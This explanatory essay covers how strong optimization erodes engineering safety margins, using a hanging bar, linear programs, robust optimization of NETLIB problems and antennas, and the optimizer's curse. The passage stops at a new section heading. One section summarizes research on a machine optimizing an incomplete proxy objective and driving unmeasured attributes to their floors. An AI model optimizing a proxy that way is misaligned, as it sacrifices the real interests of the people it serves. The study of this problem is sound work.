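# Extremal designs and the erosion of safety margins under strong optimization

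## Objectives, constraints and safety margins

Design optimization uses mathematical search to find the best design for a purpose. Engineers apply it to wings, bridges, chemical processes and electrical circuits, nearly always by computer. The designer picks a quantity to minimize or maximize, states the requirements that must hold, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the design until it finds no further improvement. An extremal design is the result of a search that reaches the best attainable value, or comes close to it. Such designs can be lighter or cheaper than anything a person would have drawn by hand, but they also tend to have small safety margins, which engineers have long relied on to cover whatever their calculations left out.

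### A bar that holds up a load

Suppose a steel bar two metres long hangs from a beam and has to hold up 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The length and type of steel are fixed, so the designer can choose only the area of the bar's cross-section, which is the *design variable*. The *objective*, the quantity to make as small as possible, is the bar's weight.

The bar also needs a *constraint*, a limit that the design must respect. Here it concerns stress, which is the load divided by the area that carries it. If this steel starts to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, an engineer who wants the bar to be capable of twice its load will halve that figure and permit no more than 125. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* gives the general rule: the allowable stress is the strength of the material divided by a number n, the safety factor. With A for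 the area in square millimetres, the whole problem is:

minimize: density × length × A

subject to: 100,000 / A ≤ 125, and A > 0

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Design Optimization* puts much larger problems in the same form, with a list of variables (wingspan, number of engines, the shape of an airfoil) instead of the single area and a list of constraints instead of the single stress limit.

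Any area of 800 square millimetres or more satisfies the constraint, and these areas form the feasible region. The lightest permitted bar has an area of exactly 800 square millimetres, is about 32 millimetres across and weighs 12.6 kilograms. Its stress is exactly 125, the most the constraint allows. Engineers call a constraint *active* when a design meets it with nothing to spare. The bar still has a reserve of strength only because the engineer set the limit at half the material's strength before the search began.

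Without the requirement that A be greater than zero, a bar with a negative area would pass the stress test, since its stress would be negative and therefore less than 125. Its weight would also be negative, so the more negative the area, the better the score. *Engineering Design Optimization*, a textbook by Martins and Ning, warns that an optimizer will exploit a missing lower bound on thickness in this way, because "negative sizes yield negative weight". This mistake is harmless because nobody would build such a bar, but less absurd gaps in a problem statement are harder to spot. In conventional design, as the textbook describes it, an engineer looks at each trial design and decides whether it is good enough. An optimization judges trial designs only by the values of the objective and the constraints, so the engineer's judgment goes into writing the problem beforehand and inspecting the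 answer afterwards. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to yield a practical design.

The objective, the constraints, the loads and the model (here, the formula that divides load by area) together form the *specification*. An engineer working without an optimizer might meet the same specification by taking a 36-millimetre bar from the rack. The bar weighs 16 kilograms and its stress is only 98, so it could carry about two and a half times its load, where the specification required twice. The extra margin came from what happened to be in stock, and an optimizer would remove it.

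### What the safety factor was for

A safety factor is usually a ratio. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, defines it as the greatest load that does not cause a given kind of failure, divided by the load actually applied. Structural engineers often reserve the term *safety margin* for the difference, capacity minus load. The lightest bar begins to yield at 200 kilonewtons and carries 100, so its margin is 100 kilonewtons. More broadly, a safety margin is the distance between the conditions a design will meet, whether load or anything else, and those at which it fails.

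Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but they began to quantify it fairly recently. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and notes that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. The practice seems to be slightly older than the term. The tubular iron railway bridges at Conway and the Menai Strait, in Wales, date from around 1850. According to Fairbairn's 1864 paper *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes*, their designers first aimed for a strength of six times the heaviest load, then raised that to eight because the material and the form were both untried.

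Wrought-iron girder bridges are an early case of an eroding safety margin. The first bridges succeeded, demand for the girders spread everywhere, and builders put up many without following the proportions that the original experiments had established. Fairbairn wrote that some were close to rupture at little more than double the permanent load, and he partly blamed contractors who tendered by weight. Failures followed, and engineers disagreed about how large the margin should be. Some wanted a breaking strength of eight or ten times the heaviest load, while Isambard Kingdom Brunel was prepared to load a bridge to a third or even two-fifths of its breaking weight. The Board of Trade, the British government department responsible, settled the matter with a single stress limit of 5 tons per square inch.

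Fairbairn objected to the form of this rule. Wrought iron resists pulling and squeezing differently, so a girder needs more metal in its top, which the load squeezes, than in its bottom, which the load stretches. A builder could get those proportions so wrong that a girder calculated to support six times its load would give way at little more than half the expected stress. Fairbairn also tested repeated loading, which the rule ignored. A machine driven by a water-wheel laid a load on a 20-foot girder and lifted it off again seven or eight times a minute, day and night. The girder had already been repaired after an earlier fracture. It took more than three million repetitions at a quarter of its breaking weight without visible harm, but broke after 313,000 at a third. Fairbairn allowed that the earlier millions might have weakened it, and he concluded that 5 tons was an ample limit for the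 stretched side. Still, a girder with a safety factor of 3 against one steady load had no such reserve against a repeated one. A safety factor protects against a particular way of failing, so, as Hansson notes, engineers may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue.

In 1914 the boiler engineer C. E. Stromeyer told an audience of ironmasters that "factor of safety" had always meant "measure of our ignorance". *Factor of Safety* (Stromeyer, 1914) divides that ignorance into three parts.

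One source of error was the loads. Textbooks taught that a load applied suddenly causes twice the stress of the same load applied gradually, and engineers used this rule everywhere. But it is true only where the load is a weight, and doubling is much too low for a collision between two elastic bodies. Another source of error was the material. Stromeyer reckoned that if nine test pieces of steel fail at 15 tons per square inch on average, with results from 14 to 16, about one piece in a thousand will fail at 12½. If the results run from 13 to 17, the one in a thousand fails at 10, and if they run from 11 to 19, at 5. Most engineers would have taken the average and applied the same safety factor to all three steels. The last source of error was theory. Engineers compared the average stress in a rivet, say 4 tons, with a breaking stress of 20 and believed they had a safety factor of 5, but the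 stress at the rivet's centre was double the average.

*Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's explanation for general readers, pictures uncertainty in load and strength as two humped curves, one for the load a structure might meet and one for the strength it might have. The safety factor sets the distance between them. When both curves are narrow, as with a water tank that can never be more than full, the engineer can use a smaller factor at no extra risk. Errors in theory fit this picture less well. Hansson lists imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error among the things a factor is meant to cover, and points out that a calculation can hardly be corrected for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful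 probability.

Some engineers think the factor covers less than this. American aircraft must withstand 1.5 times their *limit load*, the greatest load expected in service. The US Air Corps adopted the figure in 1930, at first for tail loads only, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, largely because aeroplanes built to about that standard were flying safely. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen insist that the factor is meant to cover loads beyond the limit, the deflections those loads produce, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it is not meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, variation in the material or bad workmanship, and that it protects against these only by luck. A conference paper, *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), goes further and attributes most structural failures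 to human error, which it says safety factors do not cover at all.

This dispute is partly about what a designer may count on and partly about what the extra metal will in fact absorb. The metal in a thick bar resists an unexpected gust and a misplaced decimal point equally well, but it can't cover both at once. Zipay and his co-authors are surely right that a designer who relies on the same 50 per cent margin to cover rough air, doubtful steel and a crude model has counted it three times. Hansson's point also holds, since some reserve has to cover the unknown ways of failing, and often this margin is the only one.

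Safety margins use resources that could serve other goals, so there is always pressure to reduce them. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the aircraft safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4 per cent of structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5 per cent. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes the same trade-off in forests, where a stout tree withstands storms better but may lose the competition for light to a slender one.

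### The written limit and the real one

The limit in a specification is a chosen number, and it need not be close to the object's actual point of failure. For the bar, the specification allows a stress of up to 125 newtons per square millimetre, but the steel begins to yield at 250 and breaks at about 400.

An aircraft's actual strength can be very close to the strength its specification requires. In February 2006 Airbus bent a wing of its A380 airliner upwards until it broke, to show that it could take the required 1.5 times limit load, the greatest load expected in its working life. AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* reported that the wing broke at 1.45 times limit load, about 3.3 per cent short of the target. A wing that breaks so close to its target has almost no strength that the specification did not call for. The wing failed the test, but it had still carried 45 per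 cent more than the greatest expected load. Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, said there would be no second test, only perhaps some minor local reinforcement.

Conversely, a structure can pass its tests and still be at risk. After part of a wing's leading edge evidently failed on an Australian P-3 Orion patrol aircraft, Wong and Luke, in *The Static Testing of a Lockheed P-3 Orion Wing Leading Edge*, loaded a section of the same type in a test rig. The section met its design specification and had an adequate margin even in the high-speed conditions of the failure, but they noted that the margin could disappear quickly if the metal was thinner than specified.

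### Proxies and strong optimization

The owner of the bar wants the load never to fall. No formula measures that directly, so the specification uses a calculated stress as a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Most proxies are good enough for ordinary use, since people adopt them after seeing them go together with the goal. Problems start when someone optimizes strongly for the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

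*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, where selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error; extremal, where strong selection reaches cases in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal; causal, where acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal; and adversarial, where somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. The regressional and extremal kinds matter most for a bar or a wing, because selection alone produces them, without an opponent or any interference with causes. The regressional kind includes the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than it looked.

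How much they matter depends on *optimization strength*, meaning how far a search departs from ordinary designs. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold that an option's proxy score must exceed, with a higher threshold meaning stronger optimization. Another rough measure is the number of candidates compared. Choosing among four bars on a rack is weak optimization, even on a fast computer. Allowing any diameter makes the search stronger, and allowing any shape, whether solid, hollow or tapered, makes it stronger still, because nobody has built or tested most of the candidates.

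Even the weakest of these steps can reduce safety. Suppose that during a repair someone jacks the load up from below, so that the bar, held firmly by its beam, has to push instead of pull. By the standard formula for a slender column hinged at both ends, the 36-millimetre bar from the rack would buckle at about 41 kilonewtons and the optimized one at about 25. Optimization has reduced the bar's weight by 21 per cent and its resistance to buckling by 38 per cent. Because the specification doesn't cover pushing, buckling is an *unmodeled failure mode*, a way of failing that the specification does not represent. If the bar only ever hangs, the lost resistance doesn't matter. The general question is when harder optimization reduces real safety while the design still meets every stated requirement.

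## Why the best design sits on the limits of its constraints

The lightest bar came out at exactly 125 newtons per square millimetre, the highest stress its specification allowed. Removing metal always reduces weight, so the search keeps removing it until a constraint stops it. This is obvious with a single variable, but real designs can have hundreds of variables and limits. For those, it is worth working out how many limits the best design will touch, how much each one worsens the result, and what happens when the numbers they are based on are slightly wrong.

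### Corners

The easiest large problems to reason about are *linear programs*, in which the objective and all the constraints are plain weighted sums of the variables, without squares or products. Take a cargo plane that can lift 20 tonnes and has 100 cubic metres of space. Machine parts fill 2 cubic metres per tonne and earn 300 dollars per tonne, while parcels fill 8 and earn 600. For x tonnes of parts and y tonnes of parcels, the problem is:

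maximize: 300x + 600y

subject to: x + y ≤ 20, 2x + 8y ≤ 100, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

On a graph, the permitted loads fill a four-sided shape with straight edges. One corner is the empty plane. The other three are 20 tonnes of parts, which earns 6,000 dollars, 12.5 tonnes of parcels, which earns 7,500, and 10 tonnes of each, which earns 9,000. The last earns the most of any permitted load, and it uses up both the weight allowance and the space.

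No load elsewhere in the shape can earn more than the best corner. Every point of such a shape is a weighted average of its corners, and because the earnings are linear, a load earns the same weighted average of what the corners earn. In symbols, a load θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂ and so on are the corners and the weights θ are never negative and add up to 1, earns θ₁ times the earnings at v₁, plus θ₂ times the earnings at v₂, and so on. An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it. Other loads can tie with the best corner. If parts and parcels both earned 300 dollars per tonne, every load along the edge between two of the corners, including those corners, would tie for best at 6,000 dollars.

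With two variables, a corner is a point where two limits meet. With n variables, at least n constraints are active at a corner, so the number grows with the size of the problem, although some are trivial, such as the rule that the quantity of parcels can't be negative. A cautious loader who took nine tonnes of each cargo would earn 8,100 dollars and leave two tonnes and ten cubic metres of capacity unused. The optimal load earns 900 dollars more and uses all the capacity.

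### The price of a limit

Most engineering problems are not linear. The bar's stress, for instance, is the load divided by the area. The general test for an optimum is a set of four rules called the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, after William Karush, who first set them out in his master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, whose later conference paper made them famous. Write the problem as minimizing f(x) while keeping each of several functions g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on at or below zero. The conditions attach a number λᵢ, called a *multiplier*, to each constraint:

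1. gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint
2. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every multiplier
3. λᵢ × gᵢ(x) = 0 for every constraint
4. ∇f(x) + λ₁∇g₁(x) + λ₂∇g₂(x) + … = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and steepness of a function's fastest increase. The four rules also describe a ball that rolls downhill across a fenced field and comes to rest against the fences. The ball must be inside the field (rule 1). A fence can push the ball but can't pull it (rule 2), and a fence that the ball doesn't touch exerts no force (rule 3). At rest, the pushes of the fences balance the pull of the slope (rule 4), so any small step that would improve the objective would also break an active constraint. If the objective and the constraint functions are all convex, meaning bowl-shaped or flat, any point that satisfies the four rules is an optimum. For other problems, under some technical conditions, every optimum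 satisfies the rules, but other points may satisfy them too.

A multiplier also has a practical meaning, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive from the same theory: it is the rate at which the best attainable objective improves as the limit relaxes. It is in effect the price of the constraint. On the cargo plane, one more tonne of lifting capacity would raise the best earnings by 200 dollars and one more cubic metre by 50. For the bar, whose weight is 0.0157 kilograms for every square millimetre of cross-section, rule 4 becomes

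0.0157 = λ × 100,000 / A²

and at the optimal area of 800 this gives a λ of about 0.10. Raising the stress limit from 125 to 126 would therefore save about a tenth of a kilogram. The estimate by Zipay and his co-authors of the weight that aircraft would save with a smaller safety factor is the same kind of price on a larger scale.

The multiplier is exact only for small changes in a limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, in convex problems, tightening a limit worsens the best achievable result by at least as much as the multiplier predicts, and loosening it improves the result by at most as much. For the bar, the multiplier predicts that moving the stress limit by 25 changes the weight by 2.5 kilograms. Tightening the limit to 100 actually adds 3.1 kilograms, while loosening it to 150 saves only 2.1. Each further equal reduction in the safety margin saves less weight than the one before.

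Rule 3 implies that a constraint with room to spare has a Lagrange multiplier of zero. Suppose the bar must also withstand a push of 40 kilonewtons without buckling. The lightest bar now needs an area of about 1,009 square millimetres and weighs 15.8 kilograms. The buckling limit is active and has a nonzero multiplier. The stress has fallen to 99 megapascals, which is below its limit, so raising that limit slightly would save no weight. A designer who looks only at the multipliers therefore learns which margins the optimizer has used up, but not how much remains of the others.

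### When the best point lies inside

An optimum can also lie away from every limit when the objective itself contains two opposing effects. Suppose insulation on a hot pipe costs 2 dollars a year for each centimetre of thickness, and the escaping heat costs 50 dollars a year divided by the thickness in centimetres. The total is lowest at 5 centimetres, at 20 dollars a year. If the pipe has room for 8 centimetres of insulation, the limit does not affect the optimum and its multiplier is zero. Rule 4 then reduces to ∇f(x) = 0, the condition that a curve is flat at its lowest point. If there is room for only 4 centimetres, the optimum moves to the limit and the total rises to 20.50 dollars.

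Small errors near an interior optimum do little harm because the curve is flat there. A fitter who makes the insulation 10 per cent too thick adds less than half a per cent to the yearly cost and breaks no rule. At an active constraint, any error in the wrong direction is a violation. A linear objective can have an interior optimum only if it is constant, in which case every design scores the same. Weight, material cost and drag are usually not linear, but they often keep improving in some direction until the design reaches a constraint, so the optimum lies on a limit, as in a linear program.

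### One even chance per limit

Suppose a design meets k constraints exactly, according to the calculations, and each calculation has a small error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The true value of each constrained quantity then has an even chance of lying on the wrong side of its limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the constraints hold is ½ multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that the design violates at least one is

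1 − 2^(−k)

If errors in the constraints are independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, the chance that the optimal design violates at least one constraint is 50 per cent with one active constraint, 75 per cent with two, 97 per cent with five and 99.9 per cent with ten. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the errors, so better measurements make violations smaller but no less frequent.

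Keeping a design a modest distance inside its limits greatly reduces the chance of a violation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the designer stays two standard deviations inside each of five limits, the chance of at least one violation falls from 97 per cent to about 11 per cent. At three standard deviations, it is below 1 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption. When all five calculations rest on one estimate of the load, they may all be wrong together, and then the chance of a violation is 50 per cent however many limits there are. A violation is also not necessarily a failure. A bar at a stress of 126 exceeds its written limit but is far from yielding. The practical risk depends on how far past the limit an error can push the design, and whether the limit had any reserve built in.

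### Quantities without a price

A missing constraint has a Lagrange multiplier of zero, like a slack one, but a slack constraint's multiplier can become positive as the search continues. If the first specification for the bar had included the 40-kilonewton buckling requirement, the requirement's multiplier would have stayed at zero while the bar was thick and become positive when the area reached 1,009 square millimetres, where the search would have stopped. Without the requirement, the multiplier stays at zero however thin the bar gets, so the optimizer will give up any amount of buckling resistance for even the smallest saving in weight.

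In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a simple model to study how bad the outcome can get when a person gives a machine an incomplete objective. The state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so lowering one always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and improves the proxy step by step until its score reaches the best possible value or comes arbitrarily close to it.

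Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. This end state need not be bad, since the floors might be comfortable.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. For any level of utility u, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Some state in that set has the highest proxy score. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise a counted one, provided that the floor is low enough to leave room for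 the swap. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. An optimizer whose proxy score climbs towards the maximum will eventually stay above the set's highest score, and its utility will then stay below u. Since u could be any level, the loss has no limit as long as the floors are low enough. Conversely, if the set is not bounded for some u, then some incomplete proxy exists that the machine can optimize fully without this guaranteed loss.

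Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility is 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at zero. Because utility improves at first, someone who checks the results halfway will conclude that the proxy works.

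In this example the loss stops at 14, since pushing an attribute below zero makes its square grow again and frees nothing. Physical designs usually have a similar stopping point. The bar's resistance to buckling stopped falling at 25 kilonewtons because the stress limit happened to require at least 800 square millimetres of metal. The first theorem is therefore probably the more useful of the two for engineering. It applies wherever an omitted quantity competes with a counted one for the same material, money or space, and it predicts that the omitted quantity will fall until something else in the specification, or in nature, stops it.

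The same paper proves that two remedies can work within its model. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains, but this requires control over a large and mostly unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person can regularly revise the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This is certain to help only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the earlier paper among those that propose limiting optimization power.

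### Ninety linear programs with slightly wrong numbers

The best-known evidence from real problems on how much small errors matter at an optimum comes from NETLIB. This is a public collection of about a hundred linear programs, mostly from actual applications, that programmers use to test their software. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found the optimal solutions to 90 of these programs and checked whether the solutions still met the constraints after small changes to the data.

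They first had to decide which coefficients might be wrong. A coefficient of exactly 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, such as the rule that what goes into a tank equals what comes out. But 8.598819 is probably a measurement or a forecast, which nobody knows to seven digits. So they treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in equations or were fractions with a denominator of up to 100, and varied the rest randomly by up to 0.01 per cent.

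In 13 of the 90 problems, the supposedly optimal solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the constraint's right-hand side, the number that the weighted sum has to reach or stay below. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that the violation exceeded 100 per cent in six of the 13. The worst violation, 210,000 per cent, was in a problem called PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

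Constraint 372 of PILOT4 shows how such small errors can do so much damage. It contains 28 variables, of which 20 are zero at the optimum, as one might expect at a corner. The other eight contribute one quantity of about 104,958, from which seven others totalling about 104,935 are subtracted, and the difference must be at least 23.4. At the optimum it is exactly 23.4. If the coefficients of all seven are 0.1 per cent too low, the amount to subtract is really 105 larger, and the shortfall is about 450 per cent of the required difference. An earlier survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), gives the same 450 per cent for errors of 0.01 per cent, but this must be a slip, since errors of that size would produce a shortfall of only 45 per cent.

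All seven errors are unlikely to point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1 per cent. The solution broke constraint 372 in half of them, as the even-chances argument predicts for one active constraint. In 18 per cent of the draws, the violation exceeded 150 per cent of the right-hand side.

A violation expressed as a percentage of the right-hand side looks dramatic when that side is small. A shortfall of 105 is tiny beside a flow of 105,000, and whether it matters depends on what the remainder of 23.4 is for. If that remainder is all the fuel left for the last stage of a process, the plan is useless. The result also depends on a guess about which coefficients are uncertain, and in 77 of the 90 problems no constraint was off by more than 50 per cent. Being on a limit makes violations likely, but a tiny error usually causes a huge violation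 only under some further condition, such as a small remainder between large quantities.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoided the difficulty by solving the problems again with robust optimization, which requires the constraints to hold for every case in a stated set of uncertainties. Protecting against errors of 0.1 per cent, ten times larger than those in the original test, worsened the objective surprisingly little, by at most 1 per cent.

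### An antenna of forty rings

The 2002 survey also describes an antenna that fails much worse. It consists of 40 flat concentric rings, and the designer chooses a positive or negative weight for each. The antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. In the main beam, between 77 and 90 degrees above the horizon, the response must stay between 0.9 and 1. The objective is to minimize the largest absolute response between 0 and 70 degrees, called the *sidelobe level*. This is a linear program, and its optimal solution has a sidelobe level of 0.018, at most a fiftieth of the response in the main beam.

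No one can set the weights of a physical antenna exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by a random factor within 0.1 per cent of 1 and computed the response of 100 such antennas. The sidelobe levels ranged from 97 to 536. The design was meant to respond very little outside the beam, but the antennas responded there hundreds of times more strongly than they should have within it. Within the beam, the response missed its permitted band by as much as 1,338.

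They also computed two robust designs, both for weight errors of up to 0.1 per cent. One guards against the worst possible combination of errors. The other assumes the errors are random and independent and ignores extremely unlikely combinations.

| Design | Sidelobe level without errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
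| Robust, random errors | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, worst case | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Both robust designs held up even when the errors were twenty times larger than planned.

Like the solution to PILOT4, the ordinary optimum fails because it relies on large quantities that almost cancel. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show this in *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization* with a smaller antenna made of a central disc and nine rings, all of equal area. Its optimal weights include 144,870, −138,622 and −107,247. The positive weights add up to roughly 329,877 and the negative ones to 329,873 in size. Straight up, where all ten elements contribute equally per unit of weight, the response depends only on the difference between these two totals, which is about 4. An error of 0.1 per cent in the largest weight alone is 145, far more than that difference.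 In one random trial, the greatest gap between the actual response and the target was 7.79, 125 times the gap in the error-free design.

The 40-ring antenna must also rely on cancellation. A ring with a weight of 1 contributes at most π to the response in any direction, so errors of 0.1 per cent can produce a sidelobe level of 536 only if the sizes of the 40 weights add up to more than 170,000. Yet without errors, the response never exceeds 1 in the beam or 0.018 in the sidelobes.

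The specification did not limit the size of the weights, so the optimizer used large weights even for very small gains. For the ten-element antenna, the lecture notes list the best attainable gap under different limits on weight size. The gap is 0.080 with a limit of 10, 0.066 with a limit of 10,000, and 0.062 with a limit of a million. The last 6 per cent of improvement required weights more than ten times larger, which made the design proportionally more sensitive to error.

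Robust optimization gives the weights a price. In the worst-case version, the response in each direction must stay within its limit after the designer adds an allowance for error:

x₁D₁ + x₂D₂ + … + ε × (|x₁D₁| + |x₂D₂| + …) ≤ limit

The x's are the weights, the D's are the responses of the individual rings in that direction, and ε is the largest relative error, which is 0.001 here. The allowance grows with the size of the weights even when their effects cancel. The version for random errors replaces the sum in brackets with a multiple of the square root of the sum of squares, which is normally smaller because independent errors partly offset each other. In the ten-element antenna, a robust design for random errors has no weight larger than 14.

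On paper, robustness worsened performance much more here than in the NETLIB problems. The sidelobe level of the 40-ring antenna rose from 0.018 to 0.065, more than three and a half times as high, or to 0.110, about six times as high. For the ten-element antenna, the gap grew by about 30 per cent. But the original 40-ring design achieves 0.018 only if the weights are set perfectly, so it is fairer to compare 0.065 with the level of at least 97 that the original design produces when they are not. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski think that in many applications the optimum typically lies on the boundary of the permitted set, while designs that are nearly as good lie deep inside it, and an ordinary search passes them over for any improvement, however small. Where no such designs exist, making a design robust will worsen its performance on paper by more.

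The specification for the robust antennas accounts only for errors in the weights. It leaves out small errors in a ring's radius or the signal's wavelength, although small weights will also reduce the harm from those errors.

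## How choosing the best-looking design overstates its margin

Each active constraint has an even chance of being violated if someone chose the design before doing the calculation. A violation is more likely if the design won a comparison, because errors in a design's favour help it win. If ten designs are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner looks better than it is unless all ten errors are unfavourable, which happens about once in a thousand comparisons.

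The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently described the same bias a year later. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) agrees with a reader that the bias has much the same mathematics as the older "winner's curse" in bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest price has probably underestimated the cost.

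### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

Smith and Winkler start with n options whose true values, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, are unknown. An analysis produces estimates V₁, V₂ and so on, which are unbiased: over many repetitions of the analysis, the estimates for each option would average out to its true value. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and the *disappointment* is that estimate minus the option's true value.

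For an option picked at random, the average disappointment is zero. For the option with the highest estimate it is zero or more, and the proof that Ben-Haim (2019) gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* fits on one line:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

Here "best" is the option with the highest true value, which may not be the chosen one. The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, and since the estimates are unbiased, it averages zero. The first expression is never smaller than the last, so its average can't be below zero. The average is above zero whenever the errors are sometimes large enough to lift another option's estimate above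 that of the best one. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size.

The middle expression compares the winning estimate with the highest true value of any option. It too averages at least zero, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, lists it as a separate definition of the curse. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams that searched for the best combination of 14 product features by building prototypes and running noisy tests on them. After about 400 tests, the average team believed that its favourite was worth 102.4 per cent of the best possible prototype, which is impossible, when it was really worth 94.8 per cent. By then the team had usually tested a better one, worth 97.5 per cent on average, without recognizing it.

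A search over a continuous range, such as every possible thickness of a plate, has the same bias. Each set of data gives a slightly different curve of estimated cost against thickness, and the optimizer takes the lowest point of the one curve it has. The average of the curves' lowest points can't be higher than the lowest point of the average curve, because choosing the best thickness for each curve does at least as well as using one thickness for all of them. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias this way, using Jensen's inequality, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

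### How large the overstatement gets

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value on average, is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

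For N options and errors of standard deviation σ, a common rule of thumb puts the expected disappointment at

σ × √(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule gives the right pattern of growth but overstates the size. For a thousand options it gives 3.72σ. A more accurate formula, from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is σ × (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which holds for N up to 100 million and gives 3.24σ. Ma and Tian (2025) state the standard correction to the rule of thumb, which subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) from the square root and brings 3.72 down to 3.12.

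The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from a thousand options to a million raises it only from 3.24σ to 4.87σ, or about 50%. It is also proportional to σ, so halving the error of the estimates would more than offset the increase from the extra 999,000 options.

Smith and Winkler point out that three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. When the options differ, the best one is chosen more often, and its own estimate is unbiased, so the expected disappointment is smaller. Their 2006 paper examined true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but a simulation error overstated how much these differences reduce disappointment. Their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when Δ is one standard deviation, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when it is two. At two standard deviations, the decision maker picks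 the best option 92 per cent of the time, but the other 8 per cent of cases still produce a noticeable average loss.

Picking the option with the highest estimate overstates its value less when the options share some of their errors. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75 per cent of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so on average the winner's estimate is correct. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be usual in practice. Rival plans for one oil field, for example, all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there, and competing designs for a bridge share an estimate of the traffic. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected disappointment is √(1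 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so it halves when ρ is 0.75. The shared part of the error doesn't favour the winner, but it can still make every candidate too weak at once.

### A thousand designs with a margin of 10 per cent

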